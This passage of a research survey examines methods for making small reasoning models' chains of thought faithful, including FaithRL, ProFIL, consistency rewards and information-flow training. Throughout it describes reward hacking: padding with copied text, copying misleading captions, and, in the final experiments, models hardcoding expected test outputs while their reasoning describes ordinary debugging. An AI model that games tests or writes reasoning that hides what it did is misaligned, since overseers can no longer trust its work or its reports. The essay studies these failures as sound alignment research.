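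### Scoring each sentence against a document

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, trained small reasoning models to answer questions from a supplied document. Their method, FaithRL, rewards each sentence of the reasoning that the document supports and penalizes each one that it doesn't. By "faithful" they mean, much as Ma and colleagues do, that the document supports a sentence. (*FaithRL* (2026) is a different method from the same month with the same name.)

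Small models often give a supported answer after a chain of reasoning that contains unsupported claims. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave supported answers 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its chains were free of unsupported sentences. Long chains contain many asides, so Nie and colleagues also looked for the sentences that mattered. They removed sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least likely, then traced back from it to the document in the same way. Even along this path, the reasoning was fully supported in only 39.1% of outputs.

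Nie and colleagues tested whether an unsupported sentence is harmless when the final answer is right. They took chains that contained such a sentence but ended in a correct answer, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about the same article, designed to prompt the same mistake. The distilled model failed 59.5% of these questions, and Qwen3-1.7B failed 48.8%. These rates are inflated because GPT-5.2 wrote five candidates for each case and the researchers kept the one the model got wrong most often. They also didn't compare the results with equally tricky questions built on supported sentences.

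The detector is HHEM-2.1, a classifier from the company Vectara that judges whether one text supports another. Master's students labeled 200 of the distilled model's outputs sentence by sentence, and against those labels the classifier had a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 83.3%. Training with a general language model, Qwen3-8B, as the detector instead made the trained models' answers about 2 to 6 points less accurate.

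If the final answer is wrong, every token in the output gets a reward of −1. If it is correct, the answer's tokens get +1, and the tokens in each sentence of reasoning get +1 if the classifier labels the sentence as supported and −1 if it doesn't. A token's advantage is its reward minus the average reward over all tokens in the group. Training can therefore reinforce the supported sentences in a rollout and discourage the unsupported ones, whereas ordinary GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage.

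Like R1-Reward, FaithRL gives no credit for good reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, so a chain that goes wrong only in its last sentence gets no more credit than one that was nonsense from the start. The other *FaithRL* paper criticizes rewards that penalize valid partial reasoning, and focuses its own penalties on unsupported steps.

Nie and colleagues also changed how the model samples. A program cuts the chain at the first unsupported sentence, and the model continues from the last supported one. If the classifier finds no unsupported sentence, the model writes another complete output, so the number of rollouts stays the same.

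Suppose the original version earned −1 and the new one +1. Their shared opening has an average reward of 0, so the difference in reward applies only to the text after the cut. During training, the new version scored higher 66% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. However, 35% to 61% of the new versions still contained unsupported claims.

### True sentences that add nothing

A sentence copied from the document will nearly always pass the classifier, while an inference from the document might not. The safest way to earn +1 is therefore to repeat what the document states, and the distilled model learned to do this.

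One training question was which film's director was born earlier, *Wild City*'s or *Codine*'s. The model wrote that Henri Colpi directed *Codine* and Ringo Lam directed *Wild City*, then repeatedly restated this, saying more than a dozen times that something "aligns" with the information provided. It gave the directors' birth years once, 1921 for Colpi and 1955 for Lam, but never compared them, which is the step needed to answer the question.

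The classifier can't detect this because it compares one sentence at a time with the document, without considering the question, the other sentences or the answer. Two sentences can each pass and still give no reason for the answer. If the model then names *Codine*, perhaps by guessing between two options, it earns nearly full marks for its reasoning.

To discourage padding, Nie and colleagues added what they call an information-gain penalty. An embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that a program can measure their similarity, finds the earlier sentence that most resembles the current one. If the similarity exceeds 0.9 and the document supports the current sentence, its reward becomes

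1 − 0.2 × n

where n is the number of sentences so far, including this one, that have repeated the same earlier sentence. The result cannot fall below 0. Here is how it works on three sentences, assuming that they are similar enough to count as repeats:

| Sentence | Closest earlier sentence | n | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Henri Colpi directed *Codine*. | None | 0 | 1 |
| 2. *Codine* is a film directed by Henri Colpi. | Sentence 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
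| 3. The director of *Codine* is Henri Colpi. | Sentence 1 | 2 | 0.6 |

Whether training discourages the third sentence depends on the group's average reward per token. If that average is 0.7, the second sentence still gets a positive advantage and the third gets a negative one.

A model could also exploit the formula by repeatedly paraphrasing its latest sentence. If sentence 3 resembled sentence 2 more closely than sentence 1, n would be 1 and the reward 0.8, so a model using this strategy would never lose more than 0.2 per sentence. Nie and colleagues had tried a stricter version that counted every similar earlier sentence, but it penalized long chains too heavily.

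The penalty measures repetition rather than information. Much of the first half of the *Codine* chain recounts Lam's career, including acting school and his films with Jean-Claude Van Damme. None of this bears on who was born first, but the sentences differ from each other, so the penalty probably wouldn't apply to them. SPRING's novelty reward is stricter about repetition, because a solver checks whether earlier steps already imply the new one. FaithRL has another penalty for chains that repeat too many word sequences, which mainly prevents the model from getting stuck in loops.

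### Resampling mattered more than the penalty

The table shows the distilled model's averages over five question-answering datasets. Accuracy here is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer (F1).

| Training | Answers supported by the document | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.2% | 44.9% |
| SFT on its own correct outputs | 69.7% | 47.3% |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 77.3% | 38.7% |
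| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3% |
| FaithRL without resampling | 67.2% | 54.3% |
| FaithRL without the word-repetition penalty | 74.1% | 54.7% |
| FaithRL without the information-gain penalty | 77.9% | 61.1% |

FaithRL was more accurate than outcome-only GRPO, but this baseline may be weak, because outcome-only training made the model less accurate than it was before. On Qwen3-1.7B, FaithRL led by 3.8 points (73.7% against 69.9%). It barely changed how often that model's answers were supported (91.5%, compared with 90.1% before training), while outcome-only GRPO lowered the figure to 81.8%.

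Removing resampling hurt results the most. With the sentence reward and both penalties still in place, the share of supported answers was only a percentage point higher than before training. No version keeps resampling but removes the sentence reward, so it is unclear how much that reward contributes by itself.

The information-gain penalty added 1.9 points to support and 1.2 to accuracy. These gains are small and somewhat uncertain, since results varied by about a point between runs. During training, the penalty applied at a rate of 15.5% for the distilled model and 9.8% for Qwen3-1.7B, but Nie and colleagues don't report how much padding was left afterwards.

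There is better evidence that the reasoning became more accurate about the document. Qwen3-32B, which was not used in the reward, judged the chains on NewsQA. Among the distilled model's correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21.0% to 7.5%. It also fell from 19.3% to 5.0% along the path that mattered most to the answer, which is hard to explain by the model padding its chains with true sentences. The model also used about a third as many tokens per sample in training as under outcome-only GRPO. The model did game the reward, but that doesn't seem to have undone the gains.

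### Misleading captions and planted reasoning

A reward for agreement between reasoning and answer had a worse outcome in a study led by Apple researchers. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, examined models that answer questions about images, mostly about counting and the positions of objects. They also use "faithfulness", but to mean agreement between the reasoning and the final answer, and they caution that their measure is not "a complete test of internal mechanistic faithfulness".

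Their experiments add misleading text in one of two places. For a question about how many chairs are in a picture, a program picks a wrong option at random, say five. It then either puts a caption before the question ("This is an image with five chairs") or writes the start of the model's reasoning, stating that the image shows five chairs, and the model has to continue from there.

Zhao and colleagues tested five open models that other groups had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning. Both kinds of text lowered accuracy substantially. A neutral caption ("This is an image") made almost no difference, and a correct caption raised accuracy, so the models were responding to what the text claimed, not merely to extra text. In a separate test, models had to draw a box around a described object. A false remark about which side of the picture the object was on reduced the overlap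 with the correct box by 2% to 52%, depending on the model. Planting the same claim in the reasoning reduced the overlap by 80% for one model, SpaceR.

Qwen3-32B measured consistency by judging whether the last conclusion in the reasoning matched the answer. A model could therefore reject the planted claim midway through its reasoning and still count as consistent. GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-3.1-70B repeated the task, and all three judges agreed on 92.3% to 94.2% of outputs on four of the main datasets and on 89.2% on the fifth, WhatsUp.

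Agreement between judges could reflect shared mistakes, so Zhao and colleagues also had three human annotators label each of 600 outputs. Qwen3-32B caught 167 of the 175 outputs that most annotators considered inconsistent and wrongly flagged 41 of the 425 consistent ones, a false-alarm rate of 9.6%. That is far below the rates *C2-Faith* found for judges searching whole chains for a bad step.

When wrong reasoning was planted, many of the models' correct answers contradicted the reasoning before them. The models that kept their accuracy best were also the most inconsistent, apparently because they ignored the planted text and answered from the image. Developers want both accuracy and consistency, but the two conflict here because a model whose answer follows the wrong reasoning gets the question wrong, unless it notices the error and corrects it in writing.

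The models hardly needed their reasoning to answer many of these questions. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a stock phrase with no information about the image. In 25 comparisons, covering five models on five datasets, accuracy rose in 12, fell in 12 and stayed the same in one.

Four proprietary models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost less accuracy and were more consistent. The comparison is imperfect because the experimenters could not insert the wrong reasoning directly and had to instruct these models to begin with it.

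Answers that were consistent with the reasoning weren't always right either. Given a picture of four bananas and a caption that put the number at zero, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four, noted the contradiction, concluded that the caption was a premise of the puzzle, and answered zero. That answer follows from the reasoning, so a consistency reward would not have penalized it.

### Accuracy rose and consistency fell

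To find out when the mismatch develops, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, without SFT, on about 47,000 spatial and counting questions. Some runs added 2,100 geometry problems. They rewarded only the format and the correct answer. Accuracy rose during training while consistency generally declined, even on questions without misleading text. Cao and colleagues found much the same in CORA's baseline runs.

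In some runs, Zhao and colleagues added helpful or misleading text to the training questions. Each spatial or counting question had a 40% chance of getting added text, with a 10% chance each for a correct caption, a wrong caption, correct planted reasoning and wrong planted reasoning. They included correct text because a model that saw only wrong captions could learn to distrust every caption without looking at the image.

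This augmentation brought accuracy on questions with wrong captions close to its level on unmodified questions. The model often learned to start afresh by describing the scene in its own words. Augmentation helped less against planted reasoning, perhaps because models tend strongly to continue a chain of reasoning in the direction it started. Augmentation also didn't stop consistency from drifting downwards.

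Variation between random seeds greatly limits what these comparisons can show, because the seed sometimes affected the results more than the choice of training data did.

### How the consistency reward collapsed

Zhao and colleagues then changed the reward so that a correct answer earned credit only if a Qwen3 judge found the reasoning consistent with that answer. This is stricter than R1-Reward's formula, because a correct answer with mismatched reasoning earns no more than a wrong answer.

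Without augmentation, the reward largely kept accuracy and consistency close together through training, including on questions with misleading captions. On unmodified questions, the model generally gave more answers that were both correct and consistent. Qwen3 models supplied both the reward and the measurement, so the gain in consistency may be somewhat overstated, as with CORA. The trained models also relied too readily on misleading text, so part of the restored consistency came from wrong reasoning chains that matched wrong answers.

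Training became unstable and often collapsed when the reward was combined with augmentation, though the combination should have produced a model that was both consistent and hard to mislead. In one test, the question was what lies between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates in a picture, and the caption wrongly said celery sticks. The model trained with augmentation alone went through the picture item by item, found orange sticks and answered "carrot sticks". The model trained with both augmentation and the reward wrote one sentence of reasoning, copied from the caption, and answered "celery sticks".

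Another question was whether a person in a yellow hat was standing to the right of someone in a rainbow sweater. The correct answer was no, but the planted reasoning placed the person on the right. The model trained with augmentation alone corrected this and answered "No". The model trained with both added only that the answer was therefore "right", and gave that as its answer to a yes-or-no question. Zhao and colleagues present these two outputs as representative but don't report how often this happened.

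They hypothesize that the combined reward made the helpful captions and correct planted reasoning too valuable. When the added text is correct, a model that copies it gets both the right answer and a reasoning chain that matches it.

A rough calculation shows why requiring consistency could favour copying the added text over using the image. Suppose that when the model relies on the image, it answers correctly 60% of the time, but its reasoning agrees with the correct answer in only two thirds of those cases. When it copies the text, it answers correctly half the time, since correct and wrong text are equally common, and its reasoning always matches its answer. A reward for correct answers alone then favours the image, by 60% to 50%, but a reward that also requires matching reasoning favours copying, by 50% to 40%.

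If this is the mechanism, the problem should be worst on questions where the model is weak, and a model that can already tell good text from bad might avoid it. Zhao and colleagues similarly conclude that the combination needs a base model that can already tell valid signals from invalid ones.

The judge may have provided a second shortcut. Under its evaluation instructions, an output with no reasoning counts as consistent. If the reward used the same instructions, a model could avoid every mismatch by writing no reasoning. CORA's labels, by contrast, counted a missing conclusion as inconsistent.

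### Copying as a way to agree

Both rewards measured whether two pieces of text agreed. Copying is the easiest way to make them agree, and both models learned to do it. FaithRL's model copied the document into its reasoning, and Apple's copied the caption into its reasoning and then into its answer. Neither reward required the reasoning to help get from the question to the answer. There is no sign that either model hid its real reasoning, which is a separate concern about training on written chains.

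Models can also game the reward when the detector is weak. *CLARity* reports that very small judge models fail to detect inconsistencies, and that judges with about 7 billion parameters detect them but may lack the specialist knowledge to tell real reasoning from a plausible shortcut. A stronger judge might fix the first problem and some of the second. It wouldn't stop copying, because even a perfect judge would correctly rate "celery sticks" as matching "celery sticks".

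The remedies Nie and colleagues tested address padding more directly. The information-gain penalty reduces the reward for repetition, and resampling compares two continuations of the same opening, so the model can't gain an advantage from the opening alone. Resampling had the larger measured effect, though its main purpose was to correct unsupported sentences.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, lists other approaches, including PURE, which assigns credit using the lowest step score, whereas most methods add up the scores. If a chain's steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, adding ten safe steps at 0.9 would raise the sum from 2.1 to 11.1 but leave the minimum at 0.3. Using the minimum therefore removes the incentive to pad a weak chain, although a chain of only safe sentences would still score well. Posterior-GRPO, a method for writing code, rewards reasoning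 only when the finished program works. FaithRL already has a similar condition, but its model still padded its reasoning, because a correct answer doesn't show that the reasoning was needed.

The Apple study used augmentation to counter misleading text, and this worked against captions until the consistency reward was added. Zhao and colleagues report no fix for the collapse. They propose training models to recognize when an image and its accompanying text conflict, decide which to trust, and check claims in the text against the image. Rewarding these skills would require a detector that can assess the image, not just a judge that compares the reasoning with the answer.

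## Whether the answer depends on the reasoning: supervised traces against added rewards

Neither the judge in R1-Reward nor the classifier in CORA can detect whether a model used its reasoning or wrote it to match an answer it had already picked. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, a 2026 study from Stanford University and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues turned a test for this into a measurement they could track during training, and then into a reward. They also tried supervised training on a few good reasoning chains as an alternative to the reward.

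### Causal importance and sufficiency

The first measure, causal importance, builds on the truncation test. The experimenter cuts the chain after its first k tokens, forces the model to answer, and records the probability pₖ that the model now gives to its original final answer. With T tokens in the whole chain, the score is

Causal importance = average over k of JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. In bits, it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (certainty against impossibility). Here are three chains, each cut at four points:

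| Probability of the final answer at each point | Causal importance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.13 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.40 |

The divergence between 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.53 bits. In the last chain, three of the four points differ from the end by that much, so the average is 3 × 0.53 / 4, or 0.40. In the first chain, the model would have given the same answer with only a quarter of its reasoning.

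The middle row shows that the score also depends on when the answer becomes likely. Padding after that point lowers the score, and postponing the answer raises it. A sentence that only states the answer also counts toward the score. In one chain from the paper, a model rewarded for causal importance invents two lists of numbers and then writes "The answer is: 557", although 557 is in neither list. The model would have been very unlikely to answer 557 without that sentence, so the chain probably scores well.

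The second measure, sufficiency, is meant to test whether the chain contains everything needed to reach an answer without seeing the question. A program deletes the model's answer from the chain, and a verifier model (GPT-4o-mini) uses the remaining text to reach its own answer, once with the question and once without. Sufficiency is 1 if the verifier's two answers match and 0 otherwise.

One task asks the model to rotate a grid of numbers 810 degrees clockwise. After outcome-only training, the model wrote that this equals a 90-degree rotation and gave a method: transpose the matrix and reverse the order of the rows. That method rotates the grid counterclockwise. The response also leaves out the grid's numbers, so a verifier that can't see the question has nothing to rotate. After training with a sufficiency reward, the model wrote out the transposed matrix, reversed each row and reached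 the rotated grid. A verifier can follow these steps without the question.

However, the formula doesn't compare the verifier's answer with the model's own. Another chain from a model rewarded for sufficiency adds two hexadecimal numbers, gets 0x45befea53, and then states that the answer is -0xa. After the program deletes "-0xa", the verifier can read off the sum both times, and the chain can score 1. An inconsistency reward would penalize this chain. Sufficiency therefore measures whether a chain leads clearly to some answer, even if the model gave a different one.

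### Outcome-only training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles. Each task had a separate run of 20,000 examples. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Each measure therefore held steady or rose on more than half of the tasks, which suggests that outcome-only training is unreliable rather than harmful. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks.

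The most extreme case came from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs. By the end of training, its entire reasoning chain was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt. A detector that checks only for contradictions would find none in it.

One explanation is that the model can solve many of these puzzles without a chain. To test this, the researchers trained a second set of models that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the models that answered immediately were on average about 5 points more accurate than those that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate.

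Where accuracy rose by more than 50 points, both measures reliably rose with it. They also rose on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) also reports good results for outcome-only GRPO, with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size. Training on mathematics alone improved causal structure more than any other method the paper compared, and the improvement carried over to three logic benchmarks.

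The choice of tasks probably explains most of this disagreement. Multi-step mathematics is hard to do without writing out the steps, but a model can apparently learn to rotate a small matrix without them. Model size may matter too. In models with 7 billion parameters, sufficiency generally improved during training, though causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks. No model in the Stanford study was larger than that.

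Tasks that began with higher scores for causal importance and sufficiency also tended to end with higher ones, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.62 respectively. So outcome-only training may preserve useful reasoning that the model already produces, but not create it where it is missing.

### A few supervised chains

If so, showing the model useful reasoning before reinforcement learning should help. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, including matrix rotation, small sudokus and bit counting. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to write example chains for these tasks, explaining each step as if teaching a student. Before running outcome-only GRPO, they used SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning but not the final answers, so any change SFT made to how the model answered had to come indirectly.

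| Example chains used for SFT | Causal importance after GRPO | Sufficiency after GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy ended near 30% without SFT and between roughly 50% and 63% with the larger sets of examples.

The smallest sets had a surprising effect. Two chains can show a model that a chain should contain actual numbers and intermediate results, even though they can hardly teach it to solve sudokus. Both measures then kept rising during GRPO, although the reward still checked only the answer. Without SFT, they had fallen under the same reward.

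These results probably overstate the effect of SFT somewhat. The researchers picked these eight tasks because outcome-only training had gone badly on them, so a repeat without SFT might have gone somewhat better by chance. Longer chains also tend to score higher on both measures (correlations of 0.70 and 0.59 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model), and SFT replaced very short chains with full worked solutions. Some of the gain may therefore come from having a chain at all, though the lack of one was most of the problem on these tasks.

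Supervised examples had worse results in REVEAL, where the teacher model was given the correct label and generated an argument for it. Here the prompt didn't include the answer, so o3-mini had to try to solve the problem rather than justify a known result. That difference could matter a lot, but no experiment in the paper isolates its effect.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also supports starting with SFT on reasoning. With scarce data or noisy rewards, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned substantially only after SFT on examples that contained reasoning. This SFT also raised what the paper calls "reasoning faithfulness". SFT on examples without reasoning did not work, even after extra pretraining.

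### Rewarding dependence directly

The alternative needs no expert chains. Yu and colleagues added one of the two measures to the ordinary reward:

R = correctness + α × sufficiency, or R = correctness + β × causal importance

To save computation, they measured causal importance at ten points along the chain instead of at every token. The best weight for each term was 1. With either reward, both measures ended higher than under outcome-only training, and accuracy was about the same. Three further runs with a causal-importance weight of 0.8 reached similar final accuracy, though accuracy rose more slowly at first. They ran no repeats with the sufficiency reward, because calls to the verifier were too expensive.

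With a weight of 1, a wrong answer with a sufficient chain earns as much as a correct answer with an insufficient one. Zhang and colleagues multiplied their rewards in R1-Reward because of this weakness. The weakness apparently did little harm here, perhaps because writing out intermediate results also helps the model find the answer.

A gain on the rewarded measure is weak evidence of better reasoning, since a model can raise it by gaming the reward. The effect on the other measure is more informative, because the obvious tricks work on only one of them. A model rewarded for causal importance could write filler and state its answer at the end. That wouldn't help with sufficiency, because a program deletes the answer before the verifier reads the chain. A model rewarded for sufficiency could copy the question into its chain, so that the verifier can solve the problem without the model's reasoning.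 That wouldn't raise causal importance, because the model already has the question.

In the experiments, rewarding one measure generally raised the other too, which neither trick can explain. Longer chains tend to score higher on both measures, so length may be a common cause.

The researchers also tested for copying with a stricter version of sufficiency, which removes both the answer and any paraphrases of the question from the chain before the verifier reads it. Scores still rose, so copied questions can't account for the whole gain. A chain can pass the stricter test and still be wrong or, like the hexadecimal sum, contradict the model's answer. The choice of verifier hardly matters, since scores from GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini correlated at 0.97, although both models come from the same company and may make the same errors.

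On this evidence, SFT looks like the better first step where good chains are available. It raised accuracy and both measures, while the added rewards didn't change accuracy and didn't reliably help on tasks the model could barely solve. The added rewards also made the wording of the chains less varied. But the paper plots the gains from these rewards without tabulating them, and it reports no run that combines the rewards with SFT, so the two approaches are hard to compare precisely.

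Two other methods suggest that supervised data is an efficient way to strengthen the link between reasoning and answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026) rewards a chain if it helps a second model predict how the first would answer altered versions of the question. Having a language model rewrite the unfaithful chains was five times as efficient as reinforcement learning alone. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on data that includes altered chains, biased instructions and empty instructions, so that the model learns to take its answer from the chain. It also adds a constraint when the model is in use, and reports an average relative gain of 37% in faithfulness over the strongest alternatives.

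### A theorem in favour of outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome-only training already favours good reasoning, and they offer a proof. Let p be the share of a model's chains that are correct, meaning accurate and complete. Let α be the probability of a right answer after a correct chain, and β the probability after an incorrect one. The average reward is then μ = pα + (1 − p)β. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, the expected GRPO advantages are

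Correct chain: (α − μ) / σ = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

Incorrect chain: (β − μ) / σ = −p(α − β) / σ

The first is positive and the second negative whenever α is greater than β. On average, training therefore makes correct chains more likely, even though the reward is computed without them.

The proof assumes that correct chains lead to right answers more often than incorrect chains do. It also assumes that the group of rollouts contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its average to be stable.

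Suppose half of a model's chains are correct, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3. The expected advantages are +0.61 for correct chains and −0.61 for incorrect ones. If the model can usually answer without a sound chain, so that β = 0.85, they shrink to about +0.08 and −0.08. If the answer doesn't depend on the chain at all, α equals β, both advantages are zero, and the theorem predicts no pressure towards good reasoning. This may be what happened on the tasks where causal importance collapsed, so the theorem and the Stanford results are compatible.

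The theorem also concerns averages over all incorrect chains, most of which lead to wrong answers. In the first example, an incorrect chain that reaches the right answer gets an advantage of +0.82, the same as a correct chain that does so.

This limits the improvement that the theorem guarantees. Out of 100 outputs in that example, 45 have a correct chain and a right answer, and 15 have an incorrect chain and a right answer. If training only moved probability from wrong answers to right ones, in proportion, every answer would end up right and the share of correct chains would rise from 50% to 75%. The theorem would hold throughout, but a quarter of the answers would still rest on bad reasoning, and training could no longer correct it because every reward would equal 1.

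Wen and colleagues expect more than this, because they think β will fall as training weakens spurious routes to the answer. Their training run partly supports this. The share of right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily, which a purely proportional shift wouldn't produce. Yet after 180 steps, when the model solved most of the easy training questions nearly every time, a substantial fraction of its right answers still had flawed reasoning. These shares are approximate because a model with 8 billion parameters judged the chains. Son and colleagues' blind audit of a much smaller model also found spurious solutions, at a rate of 32%.

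On the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions, the study compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after outcome-only training. When an attempt counted as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct, the trained model stayed ahead even with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The untrained model eventually caught up when only answers counted, which suggests that many of its successes were lucky. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it had none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

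One of the chains that the Stanford paper prints as an improvement reaches the right answer by luck. The problem asks for the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3, which is a square with an area of 4.5. After outcome-only training, the model describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which also has an area of 4.5. The model probably used this reasoning to reach its answer, so the chain could score well on causal importance and sufficiency even though it describes the wrong shape. An outcome reward also reinforces it in full.

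Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their first assumption can fail when pretraining biases happen to give right answers, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning. They think this is why DeepSeek needed supervised examples before reinforcement learning for R1. In their terms, SFT helps by widening the gap between α and β, which fits the effect of the o3-mini chains. But the theorem doesn't cover faithfulness, because a correct chain can still be a justification written after the fact.

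### Filtering out reasoning after the answer: ProFIL

*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) targets "reasoning theater", in which a model keeps writing after it could already have given the right answer. This is one visible sign that the reasoning isn't contributing to the answer. The paper's method, ProFIL, has a preparation stage and a training stage.

In preparation, a program stops each reasoning chain at every step and makes the model answer. The first step at which that answer is correct is the commitment point, and every later step is labeled "theater". The labels are used to train a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations (the numbers inside the network as it processes text) how likely a step is to be theater. On held-out chains, the probe ranked a random theater step above a random non-theater step 92% to 99% of the time, depending on the task.

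The probe never changes after that. During GRPO, a frozen copy of the original model processes each rollout, and the probe averages its scores over the steps. If the average reaches a threshold (0.5 on most tasks), both the reward and the advantage of that rollout become zero. Take a group with two right and two wrong answers, in which one of the right answers comes with a lot of theater:

| Rollout | Outcome-only advantage | ProFIL advantage |
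| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer, little theater | +1 | +1.73 |
| Right answer, much theater | +1 | 0 |
| Wrong answer (each of two) | −1 | −0.58 |

Training ignores the theatrical rollout instead of discouraging it, and reinforces the direct one more strongly.

The experiments used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In the table, the theater rate is the share of chains that the probe flagged. For ToolUse, it is the average share of planning blocks flagged within a chain.

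| Task | Theater: GRPO | Theater: ProFIL | Accuracy: GRPO | Accuracy: ProFIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.6% | 0% | 77.8% | 83.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.7% | 7.6% | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| ToolUse (choosing software tools) | 52.7% | 46.8% | 52.9% | 55.9% |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 1.6% | 0.8% | 62.4% | 62.4% |

The paper's headline result is a reduction of 11% to 100%, but the 100% is on GSM8K, where flagged chains fell from three out of 500 to none. On ToolUse, the confidence intervals overlap. The only large, clear reduction is on LiveCodeBench, where accuracy also fell by about four problems out of 131. The paper's main results instead give the best accuracy during training, and on that measure ProFIL leads 37% to 30%. Each version had a single training run.

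Parekh and Goyal used the same probe to train the model and to measure the result, so they looked for outside evidence. GPT-4.1, which wasn't given the probe's scores, rated 49% of LiveCodeBench chains as faithful after ordinary GRPO and 73% after ProFIL. A penalty on length produced shorter chains but raised the theater rate to 37.4%, so ProFIL wasn't simply teaching the model to write less. After training, the probe still separated theatrical from direct chains perfectly, which suggests that the model hadn't learned to hide theater from it.

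Removing theater should raise the causal importance score. If the answer's probability at four points is 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, removing the last two points raises the score from 0.13 to 0.27. But a chain whose probability starts at 0.9 scores zero at any length, so ProFIL can shorten post-hoc reasoning on such a question without making the answer depend on it. The ProFIL paper describes its target as "temporal" faithfulness, not as evidence that the reasoning caused the answer.

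The commitment point has two further weaknesses. It exists only for right answers, so when a model reaches a wrong answer early and then justifies it at length, the justification doesn't count as theater. Double-checking a right answer does count as theater, although corrections made on the way to it do not. In one example, a model first gives a dragon-slayer's distance as 1,200 feet and then corrects it to 200, and ProFIL does not penalize the correction. If the model had reached 200 first and then checked it, the check would have counted against it. Penalizing such checks could be one reason for the lower accuracy on programming problems, though a difference of four problems may also be chance.

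### Changing the update instead of the reward

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) keeps the rollouts and rewards unchanged but changes how the model learns from them. In their account, information should travel from the prompt to the chain of thought and from the chain of thought to the answer. An unfaithful model also has a direct route from prompt to answer, and ordinary training can strengthen that route.

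They tried four ways of weakening the direct route during the update:

- **Update mask** stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt when the program computes the update.
- **Gradient mask** lets the answer's tokens attend to the prompt as usual, but prevents training from strengthening that connection.
- **CoT Gradient** lets only the tokens of the chain contribute directly to changes in the model's weights.
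- **FACT** distorts the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly becomes less useful.

In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model learned arithmetic from questions that included a hint ("A Stanford professor guessed …"). The hint was right 75% of the time, so a model could score 75% without doing any arithmetic. With outcome-only training, the model increasingly followed the hint, but its chains of thought seldom mentioned it. All four changes made the chains mention the hint much more often. CoT Gradient also gave clearly higher accuracy when the hint was wrong, which means the model relied on it less.

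Mentioning a hint in the chain doesn't prove that the answer depends on the chain. The researchers therefore changed the hint's value in either the prompt or the chain and measured which change moved the answer more. With outcome-only training, the prompt gained influence relative to the chain as training went on. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the chain had about as much influence as the prompt, or more, throughout training, while FACT did less well.

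In the second experiment, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were given faulty programs to repair, along with the tests the repaired programs had to pass. The models learned to cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs. With every training method, the smaller model's programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After outcome-only training, the chains contained descriptions of ordinary debugging and almost never mentioned the table. The table appeared in the chain far more often with CoT Gradient, update mask and FACT, but not with gradient mask.

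In the paper's example, the more open chains still begin with talk of ordinary bugs, but then contain the table itself, as a draft of the program that the model submits. So the models may have learned only to write the answer in the chain before repeating it, not to explain that they were cheating. This resembles the copying in the Apple study, but here the copying is useful because someone reading the chain can see the cheating.

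The third experiment tested whether the effect carries over to an unfamiliar situation. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on ordinary mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only after training. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate without hints as the one trained on outcomes only, and it followed wrong hints about as often. When it did follow one, the hint appeared in its chain about 90% of the time, whereas this became less common over the course of outcome-only training. The researchers did not test the two masks at this model size because they required too much computation.

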